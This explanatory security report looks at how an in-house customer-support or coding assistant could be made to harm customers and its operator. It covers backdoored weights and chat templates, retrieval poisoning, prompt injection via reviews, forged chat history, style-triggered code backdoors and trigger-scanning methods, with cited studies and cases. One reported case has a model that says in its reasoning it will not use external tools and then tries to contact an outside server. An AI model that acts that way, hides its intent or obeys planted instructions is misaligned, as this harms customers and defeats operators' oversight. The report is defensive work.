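If the same link came by email, the customer's email provider would check the sender and compare the link with lists of known scams, and the customer might wonder why the email had come. A chat reply travels over the encrypted connection between the retailer's website and the customer's browser, so no email filter examines it. The customer also started the conversation, so the usual advice about unexpected messages does not help.

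An attack that the security company Permiso named ChatGPhish shows how an assistant's reputation can help an attacker. According to eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026), the researchers hid instructions in a web page and asked ChatGPT to summarise it. The summary could contain the attacker's clickable links, fake security warnings and QR codes in ChatGPT's familiar format. A QR code moves the victim to a phone, away from any protection on the computer. Images loaded from the attacker's server could also reveal the reader's internet address without a click. OpenAI answered the first report with "Not Reproducible" and had apparently not fixed the problem by the end of May 2026.

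The customer's browser still offers some protection by warning about known phishing sites, but a page that went up yesterday is unlikely to be on its lists. Customers could also check the address themselves, but *Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) cites research showing that many people don't reliably look at the address bar, and that those who do often fail to spot a misleading address.

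### Six ways the link can get into a reply

The customer would see much the same reply whichever part of the system had failed, but the engineers would have to repair different things.

| Cause | What happened | Who receives the link | Where the engineers could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered weights or adapter | Someone trained the model to add the link | Customers who type the trigger | Only in saved replies |
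| Altered chat template | Someone added a hidden instruction | Customers who type the trigger | In the template |
| Altered system prompt | An intruder on the server rewrote the instructions | Potentially every customer | In the saved prompt |
| Poisoned help document | Someone wrote a false statement on a page the assistant searches | Customers whose questions bring up the page | On the page |
| Prompt injection | Someone wrote an instruction to the assistant in a review or other text | Customers whose questions bring up the text | In the text |
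| Invented address | The model made up a plausible address, or repeated a scam from its training data | Anyone, unpredictably | Only in saved replies |

A log of the full text sent to the model quickly narrows down where a malicious address came from. If the address appears in that text, it came from the template, the system prompt or a document. If it doesn't, the model probably produced it from its weights. Asking the same question 20 times may then help distinguish a backdoor, which should give the same address nearly every time, from an invented address, which is more likely to vary. Checking the log can fail if the attacker disguised the address in the instruction, and many chat systems don't keep these logs.

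### Poisoned documents

Retrieval poisoning means planting a document for a search component to find and the model to repeat. The attacker needs no access to the model, because the retailer intends the model to rely on the documents it receives.

The search component usually turns the customer's question Q and each stored passage T into lists of numbers, using an embedding model f, and scores how close they are:

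S(Q, T) = sim(f(Q), f(T))

It pastes the few passages with the highest scores into the prompt. The planted passage therefore has to do two things, and its chance of success is the product of both:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(model repeats it, given that it was retrieved)

A planted passage that closely matches a common question is likely to be retrieved. To change the assistant's reply, it must also outweigh any genuine passages that say otherwise.

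*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what an attacker could achieve with one planted document per question. The documents contained no instructions. Each acknowledged the correct answer, described invented events that had supposedly changed it, and named authorities that supposedly endorsed the new answer. In one example, newly catalogued studio contracts supposedly prove that Hugh Grant played a 1995 film role that really went to Greg Wise. The tests used 100 questions from each of three public collections on four small open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

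| Question collection | Genuine passages searched | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115 to 127 | 86% to 91% |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 74% to 80% |
| MS-MARCO | 9,139 | 61% to 63% |

The full collections contain millions of documents, so these results are weak evidence about an assistant that searches the whole of Wikipedia. They are more relevant to the retailer, whose help pages and reviews might come to a few hundred or a few thousand passages. The test also favoured the attacker because the 100 planted documents made up nearly half of the smallest collection, though each dealt with a different question. The same language model wrote the planted documents and, in most tests, judged whether the attack had worked. Lu and colleagues did not test any defences.

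The danger to a shop may be greater than the general-knowledge questions suggested. A model can weigh a document about films against what it learned in training, but its only information about the retailer's returns address comes from the documents. It might readily accept a review claiming that returns had moved to a new website, and a filter that looks for commands would miss the review because it contains none.

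An attacker can also target the search component. *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems* (2026) describes altering the model that chooses the passages, instead of relying on documents alone. In its example, a customer asks for the support email address and receives the attacker's. Engineers often download this model from a hub too, and may give it even less thought than the one that writes the replies.

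### Prompt injection

Retrieval poisoning plants false information in the text the model reads, while prompt injection plants instructions for it to follow. Both work because the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into the chat. This mostly affects the attacker's own conversation, although the reply may later reach other people, such as support staff who open the chat. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instruction in something the assistant will read, such as a product review. The review stays in the search component's collection and can affect one customer after another until somebody removes it.

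The best evidence about ordinary shops comes from *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025). The paper studied 17 plugins that add chatbots to websites and found them on more than 10,000 sites. Fifteen of the plugins could copy text from a site into the chatbot's knowledge base without separating the owner's words from visitors' comments.

To see whether this mattered in practice, the researchers randomly chose 100 online shops with a working chatbot from the most popular plugin. Customer reviews were visible on 36 of them. Without posting anything, the researchers asked those 36 chatbots about particular reviews, and 13 repeated details found only in the reviews. The true number may be higher, since the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots declined to discuss customers. These shops used commercial models through their providers' services,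 so using a closed model doesn't remove the risk.

The success of injected instructions depends heavily on how the software labels the text. Seven of the plugins inserted website content as system text, which many models trust most. When plugins gave outside text a trusted label like this, injected instructions got the chatbot to do a forbidden task, such as writing code, in 25% to 100% of cases, compared with 0% to 25% when they labelled it properly. The retailer's engineers write this part of the system themselves, so they can put retrieved passages in the least trusted position the chat template offers. This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, and small open models may have had less training in ranking instructions than the commercial ones Kaya and colleagues tested.

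Eight plugins had a different flaw, which a home-made chat window could easily have too. They stored the conversation in the visitor's browser, which sent it back with each message, and they did not check whether the visitor had changed it. A visitor could therefore forge earlier replies and, in seven of the plugins, system instructions. This made it three to eight times easier to get unintended behaviour from the assistant. The retailer can avoid this by storing the conversation on its own server and accepting only the newest message from the browser.

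A strict system prompt also helped in the tests, but mainly against attempts to give the chatbot a different task. It did much less to stop an attacker from misusing the chatbot's tools.

### Addresses that nobody planted

A model can also send customers to a bad address when nobody has attacked the retailer. It writes web addresses the way it writes all text, by choosing likely tokens, so an address it gives may not be real.

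In 2025 the security company Netcraft asked models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 well-known brands. It used ordinary questions, such as one from a customer who had lost a bookmark. According to Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, the answers included 97 domains (the part of a web address that someone registers). Of these, 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered or inactive, and five belonged to unrelated businesses. An attacker could register one of the unclaimed domains and wait for a model to recommend it.

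These were closed models from an earlier generation, and Netcraft sells services that find and remove phishing sites. It counted domains, not replies, so the finding that 34% were wrong does not mean that a third of customers would have received a bad link. Smaller brands did worse than global ones in the test, probably because less text about them reaches the training data. This is a bad sign for a mid-sized retailer running a small model. However, the retailer's assistant has the help pages in its prompt, so it has less need to guess when they contain the right address.

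Some models also repeat real scam addresses from their training data. In November 2024 a programmer asked ChatGPT for a script to trade cryptocurrency. The script sent the programmer's wallet key to a fraudulent service, and about $2,500 disappeared within 30 minutes. The scammers had spread documentation for the service across GitHub and other sites that programmers trust.

To find out whether this was an isolated case, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025), in *Scam2Prompt*, collected the text of 28,570 pages from lists of known scams and used language models to turn it into harmless programming requests a developer might plausibly make. They gave the requests to four models, including the open-weight Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, and checked every web address in the resulting code with three services that detect malicious sites. On average, 4.24% of the generated code contained a malicious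 address.

The final version of *Scam2Prompt*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives much higher figures. Seven models released in 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced malicious code for 12.9% to 47.3% of 1,377 harmless requests. The researchers built this test from requests on which all four older models had failed, so it measures how far the problem persists in newer models, not how often it occurs. The 4.24% figure comes from requests modelled on scam sites, so the rate for everyday programming is presumably lower. Both results are for code, and nobody has run the equivalent test on customer support questions.

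The results show that a model can pass on a malicious address without a backdoor, a trigger or an attacker who knows of the company. Comparing the retailer's files with the publisher's originals would reveal nothing wrong. The harmful-content filters also did poorly, flagging fewer than 0.3% of cases in the 2025 version, perhaps because a scam address in tidy code doesn't resemble the hateful or dangerous text they mostly look for.

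### What has happened to real companies

Researchers and criminals have both attacked customer service assistants, but the reported cases differ from the retailer's situation in important ways.

The criminals' largest success was at Meta, where an AI support assistant helped people who could not get into their Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker asks the assistant to link somebody else's account to a new email address. The assistant sends a code to that address, and the attacker uses it to reset the password. The hackers briefly defaced the Obama White House's account, among others. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected by the breach, which started on 17 April and which Meta discovered on 31 May. This is an upper limit, because some of the people who reset their passwords may have been the accounts'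 real owners, according to SecurityWeek.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska's attorney general states that the AI tool "functioned as intended" and that, because of a bug, separate code had not compared the email address with the one on the account. If so, a more capable model would not have helped, and the missing check belonged in ordinary software. Accounts with a second login step were safe, which is a good reason for the retailer to offer one. It would also limit the damage from a stolen password, although a fake login page can ask for the code as well.

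Attackers can also use a chatbot's replies against a company's staff. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) reports that the site's researchers used a single message of about 400 characters to get Lena, Lenovo's support chatbot, to include program code in a reply. Lenovo's chat software ran the code instead of displaying it as text, a flaw called cross-site scripting. The system had also saved the reply, so when the researchers asked for a human, the support agent's browser ran the code too and sent them the agent's login cookies. Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025) adds that the same method could have redirected agents to malicious sites. Lena ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, a closed model. Lenovo fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

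The demonstrations closest to the retailer's problem come from Intigriti, which runs programmes where firms pay researchers for finding flaws. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes research that earned more than $50,000 in such payments. Many chatbots will email a copy of a conversation, so an attacker can type a phishing message into the chat and have the company send it. One chatbot also accepted messages by email without verifying the sender. By posing as the victim, the researchers got it to send the victim a phishing email from the company's real support address. Email filters give little protection against this because the company really did send the message.

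They also poisoned the documents that some assistants draw on. In one case, a comment on a company's forum mentioned a promotional code that didn't exist, and the assistant could then cite the code to customers as real. In another, they obtained a profile page at an address that the company's indexing software read on every pass, and wrote instructions on it that took effect whenever a customer typed a certain phrase. To customers, this would seem much like a backdoor in the weights, but inspecting the model would not reveal it.

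Criminals also plant false contact details for public AI services to pick up. According to Gizmodo, the security company Aurascape found that scammers had got fake customer service phone numbers into the answers of systems such as Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. A customer who asks one of those services for the retailer's number could reach a criminal without visiting the retailer's site.

| Case | Model | Who did it | What happened to people |
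|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo's chatbot, 2025 | GPT-4, hosted by its provider | Researchers | No reported victims |
| Instagram's support assistant, 2026 | Meta's own system, model not named | Criminals | Up to 20,225 accounts taken over |
| ChatGPhish, 2026 | ChatGPT, hosted by its provider | Researchers | No reported victims |
| Intigriti's tests, 2026 | Not named | Researchers | No reported victims |

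None of these cases is known to have involved a downloaded open-weight model running on a company's own servers, though some of Intigriti's unnamed companies could have used one. There appears to be no confirmed public case of a tampered in-house model sending customers malicious links.

One apparent case is fictional. Trend Micro published a detailed account of attackers taking over the chatbot of FinOptiCorp, a financial company it said was fictitious. In the story, the attackers send the chatbot odd messages until an error reveals that it reads outside data, then hide an instruction in a review. Underhill (2025), in *AI Chatbots Used as Backdoors in New Cyberattacks*, later reported that a real campaign had followed largely the same steps, and attributed the account to Trend Micro's researchers.

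The nearest real precedent, which involved no AI, is a 2024 attack in which criminals broke into the support portal of Mercku, a router maker. *Hacked Customer Support Portal Being Used to Send Phishing Emails* (Sjouwerman, 2024) reports that customers who filed a ticket got an automatic reply that tried to trick them into giving up access to their cryptocurrency accounts. Criminals therefore already see the value of a company's support replies. An AI assistant would make such attacks more flexible because it can fit the lie to each customer's question.

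The lack of confirmed cases is somewhat reassuring, but many victims would never connect a theft with a chat about a parcel weeks earlier. Even if a customer suggested the connection, a company that kept no record of its assistant's replies could not confirm it.

### How many passwords one link could steal

With no real cases to count, the harm has to be estimated from assumptions. The number of passwords stolen each day is

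D = N × t × s × c × p

where N is the number of chats a day, t the share that contain the trigger, s the share of those in which the model includes the link, c the share of customers who click, and p the share of those who enter a password. Suppose a large shop has 10,000 chats a day and the trigger appears in 2% of them. With a success rate of 90%, which is about what Fogel and colleagues measured with altered chat templates, 180 customers a day would receive the link. If 10% of them click, and 20% of those enter a password, the attacker gets 3.6 passwords a day, or about 108 in a month.

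The 2%, 10% and 20% are guesses, and the volume is too high for the retailer in the running example, which receives about 33 support tickets a day. If 300 people a day used its chat window, the attacker would get roughly one password every nine days.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others fixed. The range for the model's success rate is the one Fogel and colleagues found across 18 models, and the other ranges are judgments.

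| Assumption | Low and high values | Stolen passwords a day |
|---|---|---|
| Chats that contain the trigger | 0.1% to 20% | 0.18 to 36 |
| Model includes the link | 39% to 100% | 1.6 to 4 |
| Customers who click | 2% to 30% | 0.7 to 10.8 |
| Clickers who enter a password | 5% to 50% | 0.9 to 9 |

The number of stolen passwords depends mostly on the trigger phrase. An attacker who guesses a phrase that shoppers use all the time steals 200 times as many passwords as one who picks a rare phrase, whereas a model that follows instructions more reliably increases the number only slightly. An intruder who rewrites the system prompt needs no trigger and would steal 180 passwords a day under the same assumptions.

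The total harm also depends on how long the link stays up. Suppose one in 500 customers who see the link reports it, and the retailer removes it at once. On average, the assistant would show the link 500 times before the first report, and at the original rates of clicking and typing, about ten customers would lose their passwords. Showing the link 500 times takes about three days if the attacker chose a trigger that appears in 2% of chats, and nearly eight weeks if it appears in 0.1%, but the total is about ten either way. If only one customer in 5,000 reports the link, or support staff ignore the first nine reports, the total rises to about 100. The retailer can limit the harm by putting a "report this reply" button in the chat window and having someone read the reports every day.

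### Stopping the link before a customer sees it

The most useful defences act on the reply after the model has written it, so they work whichever of the six causes produced the link.

The simplest defense is an approved link list. Software between the model and the chat window finds every web address in a reply and removes any whose domain is not on the list. The retailer's list would be short, perhaps its own site, its payment company and its couriers. The software must compare the whole domain, because a check that only looks for the shop's name somewhere in the address would accept a scam domain with that name added at the front. If the window shows replies word by word, the software must also hold back each address until it is complete.

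Such lists have gaps. Netcraft saw the AI search service Perplexity recommend a fake Wells Fargo login page hosted on Google Sites, where anyone can publish. A company that approved Google's whole domain because it keeps some documents there would let that page through. A page on the retailer's own site that automatically forwards visitors elsewhere would leave a similar gap. The model could also write an address in a disguised form that the software doesn't recognise, or give a telephone number or email address, so the list should cover those too.

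Some teams may prefer to have a second AI model check each link instead of maintaining a list. Koide and colleagues tested AI systems that inspect websites for phishing and found that hidden text on a page could make them classify it as safe or fail to answer. Their defence did better by combining clearer instructions and output checks with a list of brands' genuine domains. A fixed list isn't vulnerable to hidden text, and is probably the better choice for a shop that needs only a few dozen links.

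In a stricter method, ordinary code supplies every link. The model ends its reply with a label such as "returns page", and the code looks the label up in a table and inserts the link. For parcel tracking, the code would fetch the link from the order system. A compromised model could still choose the wrong label, but that would only send the customer to another of the retailer's own pages. The software still has to delete any address the model writes out in full, or an attacker could bypass the labels.

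The chat window can also display replies as plain text, with no clickable links, images or formatting. This would have stopped the Lenovo attack, in which the browser treated a reply as code, and the images that ChatGPhish used for tracking. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) connects careless handling of AI output with older web flaws such as cross-site scripting, so the retailer's web developers should already know the remedy. Customers could still copy an address into the browser, but fewer would. If the share who visit the page fell from 10% to 1%, the estimate would drop from 3.6 stolen passwords a day to 0.36. The retailer can combine both methods by showing the model's words as plain text and adding clickable buttons only for links that its own code inserts.

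| Defence | Link to a lookalike site | Fake telephone number | Code hidden in a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved link list | Stops it, unless the address is disguised | Stops it only if the list covers numbers | Does not stop it |
| Links inserted by code | Stops it if the software also deletes other addresses | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |
| Plain-text display | Customers can still copy the address | Does not stop it | Stops it |

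Emailed transcripts need their own checks because an attacker can write the customer's side of the conversation. The link filter should therefore cover the customer's messages as well as the assistant's. The retailer should send transcripts only to the address it has already confirmed for the account, and should not trust the sender's name on incoming email. It would be safer still to email a short fixed notice that a transcript is ready and let the customer read the transcript after logging in, because an attacker could not write any part of the notice. Customers who chat without an account would have to save a copy from the chat window themselves or do without one.

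## Attacks on the organisation itself through code, decisions and tool use

A compromised model can also harm the organisation that runs it when staff use code it wrote or trust its judgments, or when other software carries out its instructions.

Suppose the retailer's engineers also run an open-weight coding model, which suggests code as they work on the website. If they accept a suggestion with a security flaw, the flaw goes live with the site, and an attacker can exploit it weeks later without contacting the model. Running the model on a machine with no internet connection doesn't prevent this, because the engineers copy its output to the live website.

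### Backdoors in coding models

An attacker who plants a backdoor in a coding model needs a trigger that programmers will supply unknowingly. *Poison with Style*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses the code's layout as the trigger. Many teams run an automatic formatter, a program that tidies spacing and line breaks without changing what the code does. The paper found that 68% of the popular Python projects it checked on GitHub required a standard style. In such a team, the formatter can put the trigger into every file.

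The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder, a coding model with 32 billion parameters, in two rounds. In the first, they used more than 100,000 real scripts in five popular styles to teach the model to tell the styles apart. In the second, they trained it to complete code in one style, Yapf, with a flawed function and other code with a safe one. They ran the second round separately for five common kinds of flaw, using roughly 14,000 to 33,000 examples each time. That is far more than ProjectDiscovery's 125 poisoned examples, but the attacker here controls the whole training set.

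The table gives the share of the poisoned models' suggestions that contained the flaw.

| Flaw | Generated test code, trigger style | Real code for a related task, trigger style | Random real code, trigger style | Generated test code, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to check input | 94.9% | 90.9% | 46.8% | 3.2% |
| Letting outsiders reach private files | 87.6% | 64.8% | 29.8% | 12.8% |
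| Running an outsider's text as a system command | 93.0% | 80.9% | 30.8% | 24.4% |
| Running an outsider's code in a visitor's browser | 94.1% | 95.2% | 83.2% | 17.7% |
| Running an outsider's text as a database query | 67.2% | 35.3% | 1.0% | 25.3% |

The paper's headline figure of 95% is for one kind of flaw in code that a language model generated for the experiment. Results on real code were mostly lower, and the database flaw almost never appeared in random scripts, probably because many of them don't use a database. The column for related tasks best indicates the risk to a company whose website handles logins and payments.

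The backdoor also made the models somewhat worse at ordinary programming. The loss is less than 5% according to the abstract, but in the detailed results the 95% model scored 5.4 and 6.9 percentage points lower on two standard tests. The model with the database flaw scored 11.6 points lower on one of them. Engineers could notice this only if they ran the same tests on the original model.

Telling the model to avoid the flaw did not change the 95% figure. Further training on 8,000 secure scripts did little to fix a smaller poisoned model. But the researchers counted a suggestion as vulnerable only if CodeQL, GitHub's code-scanning tool, flagged it. A team that ran the same checks on all new code would have been warned about every successful attack in the table. An attacker could try to train a model on flaws that CodeQL misses, which this experiment did not measure.

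The purpose of the code can also trigger a backdoor. AISLE, which sells security software, used the same training recipe to make an adapter for each of five open-weight models: two of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Cohere's North-Mini-Code and IBM's Granite 4.1. Each adapter was meant to make its model repair security bugs and, if the file belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, also insert a harmless line that wrote a word to the system log.

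Of the 2,500 training examples, 802 contained the extra line. Another 787 had the same bugs and repairs in other programs, including other operating systems, but without the line. These taught the models to react to Linux specifically, not to that kind of code in general.

AISLE then gave each model 941 test prompts. All five models inserted the line in all 613 Linux repairs and in none of the 328 other prompts. Most of the Linux repairs involved files that were not in the training data. The models also repaired the bug every time, so a reviewer who checked only the repair would have approved the code. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one graphics card and cost about $30.

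The five models came from developers in China, the United States and Canada, so a model's country of origin offers no protection against someone who alters a copy. The perfect scores are less informative, because learning to insert one fixed line is much easier than learning to write a working flaw that suits the surrounding code. *Poison with Style* is a better guide to how often a real flaw would appear. AISLE provides evidence that the trigger can be very precise. A model might recognise the retailer's payment code in the same way and behave normally everywhere else.

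### Qwen3-Coder and the US defence contractor

Some models write weaker code for certain customers even though nobody is known to have tampered with them. In October 2026 the security company Hirundo published a test of Alibaba's open-weight coding model Qwen3-Coder, described in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026). Hirundo repeatedly asked the model to build the same web service, where users log in and store private text, and changed only the customer named in the system prompt. It then attacked each app with ready-made exploits from a public benchmark and counted it as hackable if any of them worked.

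Of the 190 apps for "a US defense contractor", 70% were hackable, compared with 59% of the 190 for "a Chinese defense contractor". The widely reported 19% difference is relative (70 divided by 59). The absolute difference is 11 percentage points, and with samples of this size the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 21 points.

Adding a security instruction to the prompt did not help. With that instruction, 74% of the apps for the US contractor were hackable, compared with 59% of those for customers described neutrally. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were also 28% more likely than apps for a neutral customer to let any user read everyone else's private text.

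Hirundo tested one model on one task. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), from the news site anoni.net, points out that Hirundo chose this task because the gap had been clearest there in a small trial of 11. Choosing a task this way tends to exaggerate the gap. Hirundo also has a commercial interest, since it repairs models for companies and published a modified Qwen3-Coder alongside the results. As of 1 November, anoni.net had found no independent replication and no response from Alibaba's Qwen team.

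Earlier tests point in the same direction. In May 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton (2026) ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and varied the customer named in the system prompt. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026), three of the Chinese models wrote code with more flaws for the US government. Qwen3-Coder had the largest increase, with about 130% more flaws than for a neutral user. This figure isn't comparable with Hirundo's, which counts hackable apps. The fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, had the fewest flaws of all five models, including Claude. The security company CrowdStrike reported a similar pattern in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*. According to Luria, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 27.2% of the time when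 the request mentioned Tibet and 19% of the time otherwise.

Somebody may have deliberately trained the models to do this, but no one has produced evidence of it. Booz Allen Hamilton says its results do not show backdoors or deliberate insertion, and Hirundo says its study cannot determine whether the behaviour was deliberate. According to Lawfare, CrowdStrike considers deliberate training unlikely. It suspects that training DeepSeek's model to favour the Chinese government's positions may, as a side effect, have taught it to associate some groups with negative qualities, which then affected its work for them.

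The type of customer may matter as well as the country. After Hirundo retrained Qwen3-Coder to remove its political alignment, the three gaps were no longer statistically significant. But anoni.net notes that in another comparison, the modified model still wrote weaker code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer. Hirundo attributes this remaining effect to the kind of organisation. It also argues that its repair proves the problem is in the weights, which is probably right but doesn't explain how the problem got there.

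This is a measured bias, a difference in averages with an unknown cause, whereas a planted backdoor is put there on purpose. AISLE's trigger raised the rate of the extra line from 0% to 100%, while naming the US contractor instead of the Chinese one raised the share of hackable apps from 59% to 70%. An attacker would gain little from that increase, since most of the apps were hackable anyway. But a small gap would be easier to deny, so its size alone can't rule out intent.

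The organisation should respond in much the same way in either case, because all models write insecure code fairly often. Veracode (2026), which sells code-security testing, found that the best of 11 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed 68% of its security tests, while the worst, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max, passed 50%. Scanning and reviewing all generated code addresses both ordinary and political flaws. A company worried about the bias could also leave its name and industry out of the system prompt, though file names and comments might still reveal them.

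### Decisions that staff stop checking

Organisations also use models to make decisions, such as which security alerts need a person's attention. Karlsen and Eilertsen's November 2025 study uses a scenario in which a security team at a critical infrastructure operator keeps its data on its own machines and sorts alerts with an in-house model. About 90% of the alerts need no action. After a successful trial of several months, the team finds a fine-tuned version of the same model with a better benchmark score and switches to it. Whoever made that version had trained it to dismiss every alert about one user, Alice.

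In the experiment, 100 mislabelled alerts were enough to make both poisoned models dismiss every malicious alert about Alice. A team that compared the new version only with the old one would still have seen the general benchmark score rise from about 18% to 82.7%.

However, the scores suggest a cruder failure than a hidden blind spot. The original Qwen model's 17.3% and the poisoned models' 82.7% add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the original had called every alert malicious and the poisoned models had called every alert harmless. In that case, the team would soon have noticed that it was no longer receiving alerts. AISLE's test is therefore better evidence that a backdoor can stay selective.

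Staff can check for a selective blind spot by rereading a random sample of the alerts the model dismisses. Suppose it dismisses 1,000 alerts a week, and five of them are genuine ones about Alice. If someone rereads 50 a week, the chance of seeing at least one of the five is about 23% in the first week and about 92% over ten weeks. That may be too slow for a serious break-in, so the team could also have ordinary software send the most dangerous kinds of alert, such as those for a known password-stealing program, straight to a person. The retailer could use the same approach if a model screened its orders for fraud.

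### From a sentence to an action

A language model produces only text. To let it act, engineers list tools in the prompt, and the model calls one by writing a structured request containing, for example, the name of a refund tool, an order number and an amount. Ordinary software carries out the request with its own login to the company's systems. The software cannot distinguish a request prompted by a customer's genuine complaint from one caused by a backdoor or an instruction hidden in a review. This is how ProjectDiscovery's model could send out saved credentials, and how a shopping agent with an altered chat template disclosed test card details.

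Software usually acts on a model's bad answer at once, whereas a person could ignore it. The consequences depend on what the software is allowed to do. In October 2026, the Canadian company Cohere, which develops competing models, asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. According to International Business Times UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*, the model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use external tools, then examined the machine it was running on and tried to send a test string to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. The attempt failed because the test machine had no internet connection, but Cohere said the attempt could have succeeded on a developer's laptop.

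The behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, but Cohere calculated that a service handling 10 million actions a week could see up to 100 attempts a week. According to The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server*, outside researchers suspected that the model had learned the behaviour in training. If Alibaba's training exercises routinely stored files on its own cloud, the model would have learned to do the same elsewhere. Critics also objected that Cohere had investigated by typing the start of a network command and letting the model finish it. Cohere replied that the original attempt happened without such help, and published its records. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reported that Cohere could not establish whether the behaviour was deliberate and that Alibaba was not immediately available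 for comment.

Blocking the connection worked even though no one knew the cause, which makes access rights the most dependable limit on this kind of harm. Reading the model's reasoning would have been misleading, because in it the model ruled out what it went on to do.

The retailer might want its assistant to do more than answer questions. Each new ability has a worst case, which ordinary software can limit.

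| Ability | Worst case with a compromised model | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Look up orders | It reveals any customer's address and purchases | The software takes the customer's identity from the login, never from the model |
| Issue refunds | It pays out large sums for no reason | A cap on each refund and on the daily number, with payment only to the original card |
| Send email | It sends scams from the company's real address | Fixed messages, sent only to the address on the account |
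| Run commands | It steals keys or changes the website | A separate machine with no saved keys and no internet connection |

The limits also allow the engineers to calculate the largest possible loss in advance. For refunds it is

L = c × n × d

where c is the cap on each refund, n the number allowed per day and d the number of days before someone notices. With a cap of $50, 20 refunds a day and three days, the retailer could lose at most $3,000. Better monitoring reduces d, but the other two limits hold even if nobody is watching.

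Tools that are fairly safe on their own can be dangerous together. An assistant that can read a customer's order but can reply only to that customer has few ways to leak it. If engineers also let the assistant fetch web pages, it could leak the order details by including them in the address of a page it requests. Engineers should therefore review the whole set of tools whenever they add one.

The software can wait for an employee's approval before taking rare and expensive actions. Approval works badly for frequent actions, since someone who has to approve hundreds of small refunds a day will probably stop reading the requests. The retailer could let the software handle refunds under the cap and send only the larger ones to a person.

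## Whether testing can find a hidden backdoor

Refund caps and link filters work even if the model has a backdoor, but the retailer's engineers would still like to know about one before launch. Trying the assistant on sample questions usually misses a backdoor, because it has no effect unless a question contains the trigger.

### The odds of meeting the trigger by chance

Suppose the trigger appears in a share p of test conversations. One conversation lacks it with probability 1 − p, so the chance that at least one of N conversations contains it is

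P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| Share of conversations with the trigger | Chance that 1,000 tests include it | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Almost 100% | About 150 |
| 0.1% | 63% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | About 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 1% | About 300,000 |

A set of 1,000 tests would almost certainly include a common trigger, such as a question about delivery. It would probably miss a phrase that appears in one conversation in 10,000, but at 300 chats a day, customers would use that phrase only about once a month.

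The retailer could run 30,000 tests on its own server and use simple software to extract every unfamiliar link from the replies. Wrong answers without links would be much harder to spot. The model may also sometimes ignore the trigger. If it obeyed only 39% of the time, the lowest rate for visible links in Fogel and colleagues' tests of altered chat templates, the engineers would need about 77,000 tests instead of 30,000.

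The chance that a test sets off a backdoor depends on which questions the engineers choose. If the trigger is an odd string that the attacker plans to put in a product review, it appears in none of the tests, and running more of them or repeating the same 1,000 questions 30 times won't help. Real questions from the ticket archive make better tests than invented ones, but they contain only what past customers typed.

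Even a suspicious reply can be hard to interpret. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran more than 200 experiments with eight kinds of backdoor attack. The original Mistral 7B model complied with 84% of harmful requests. After the researchers planted a backdoor triggered by a single word, the model complied with 58% without the word and 90% with it. A tester who didn't know the word would have judged the backdoored model safer than the original.

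### Searching for the trigger

Customers of a closed model can only send it messages and study the replies. Users of an open-weight model can also analyse its weights and internal calculations, as Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Open Be Too Open?* Most methods for finding backdoors need this access.

Testers cannot try every possible trigger, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases. Microsoft researchers describe a way to narrow the search in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). They noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples from their training, including the trigger.

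Their scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and has it continue the text under 510 different settings. It collects strings that recur in the outputs, cuts them into pieces, and adds each piece x to some ordinary prompts. It then gives each piece a score, where lower is more suspicious:

L(x) = γA + δH + ζD

A measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on x during processing, which is unusually little when x is a trigger. H measures how varied the replies are, and D measures how likely the model still is to give its usual reply. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the parts. The scanner takes the ten most suspicious pieces and flags the model if any of them changes its replies enough.

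The researchers tested 47 backdoored models. In 41 of them, the backdoor produced a fixed hostile sentence, and in the other six it produced insecure code.

| Model | Fixed sentence, found | Insecure code, found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 | Not tested |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | Not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
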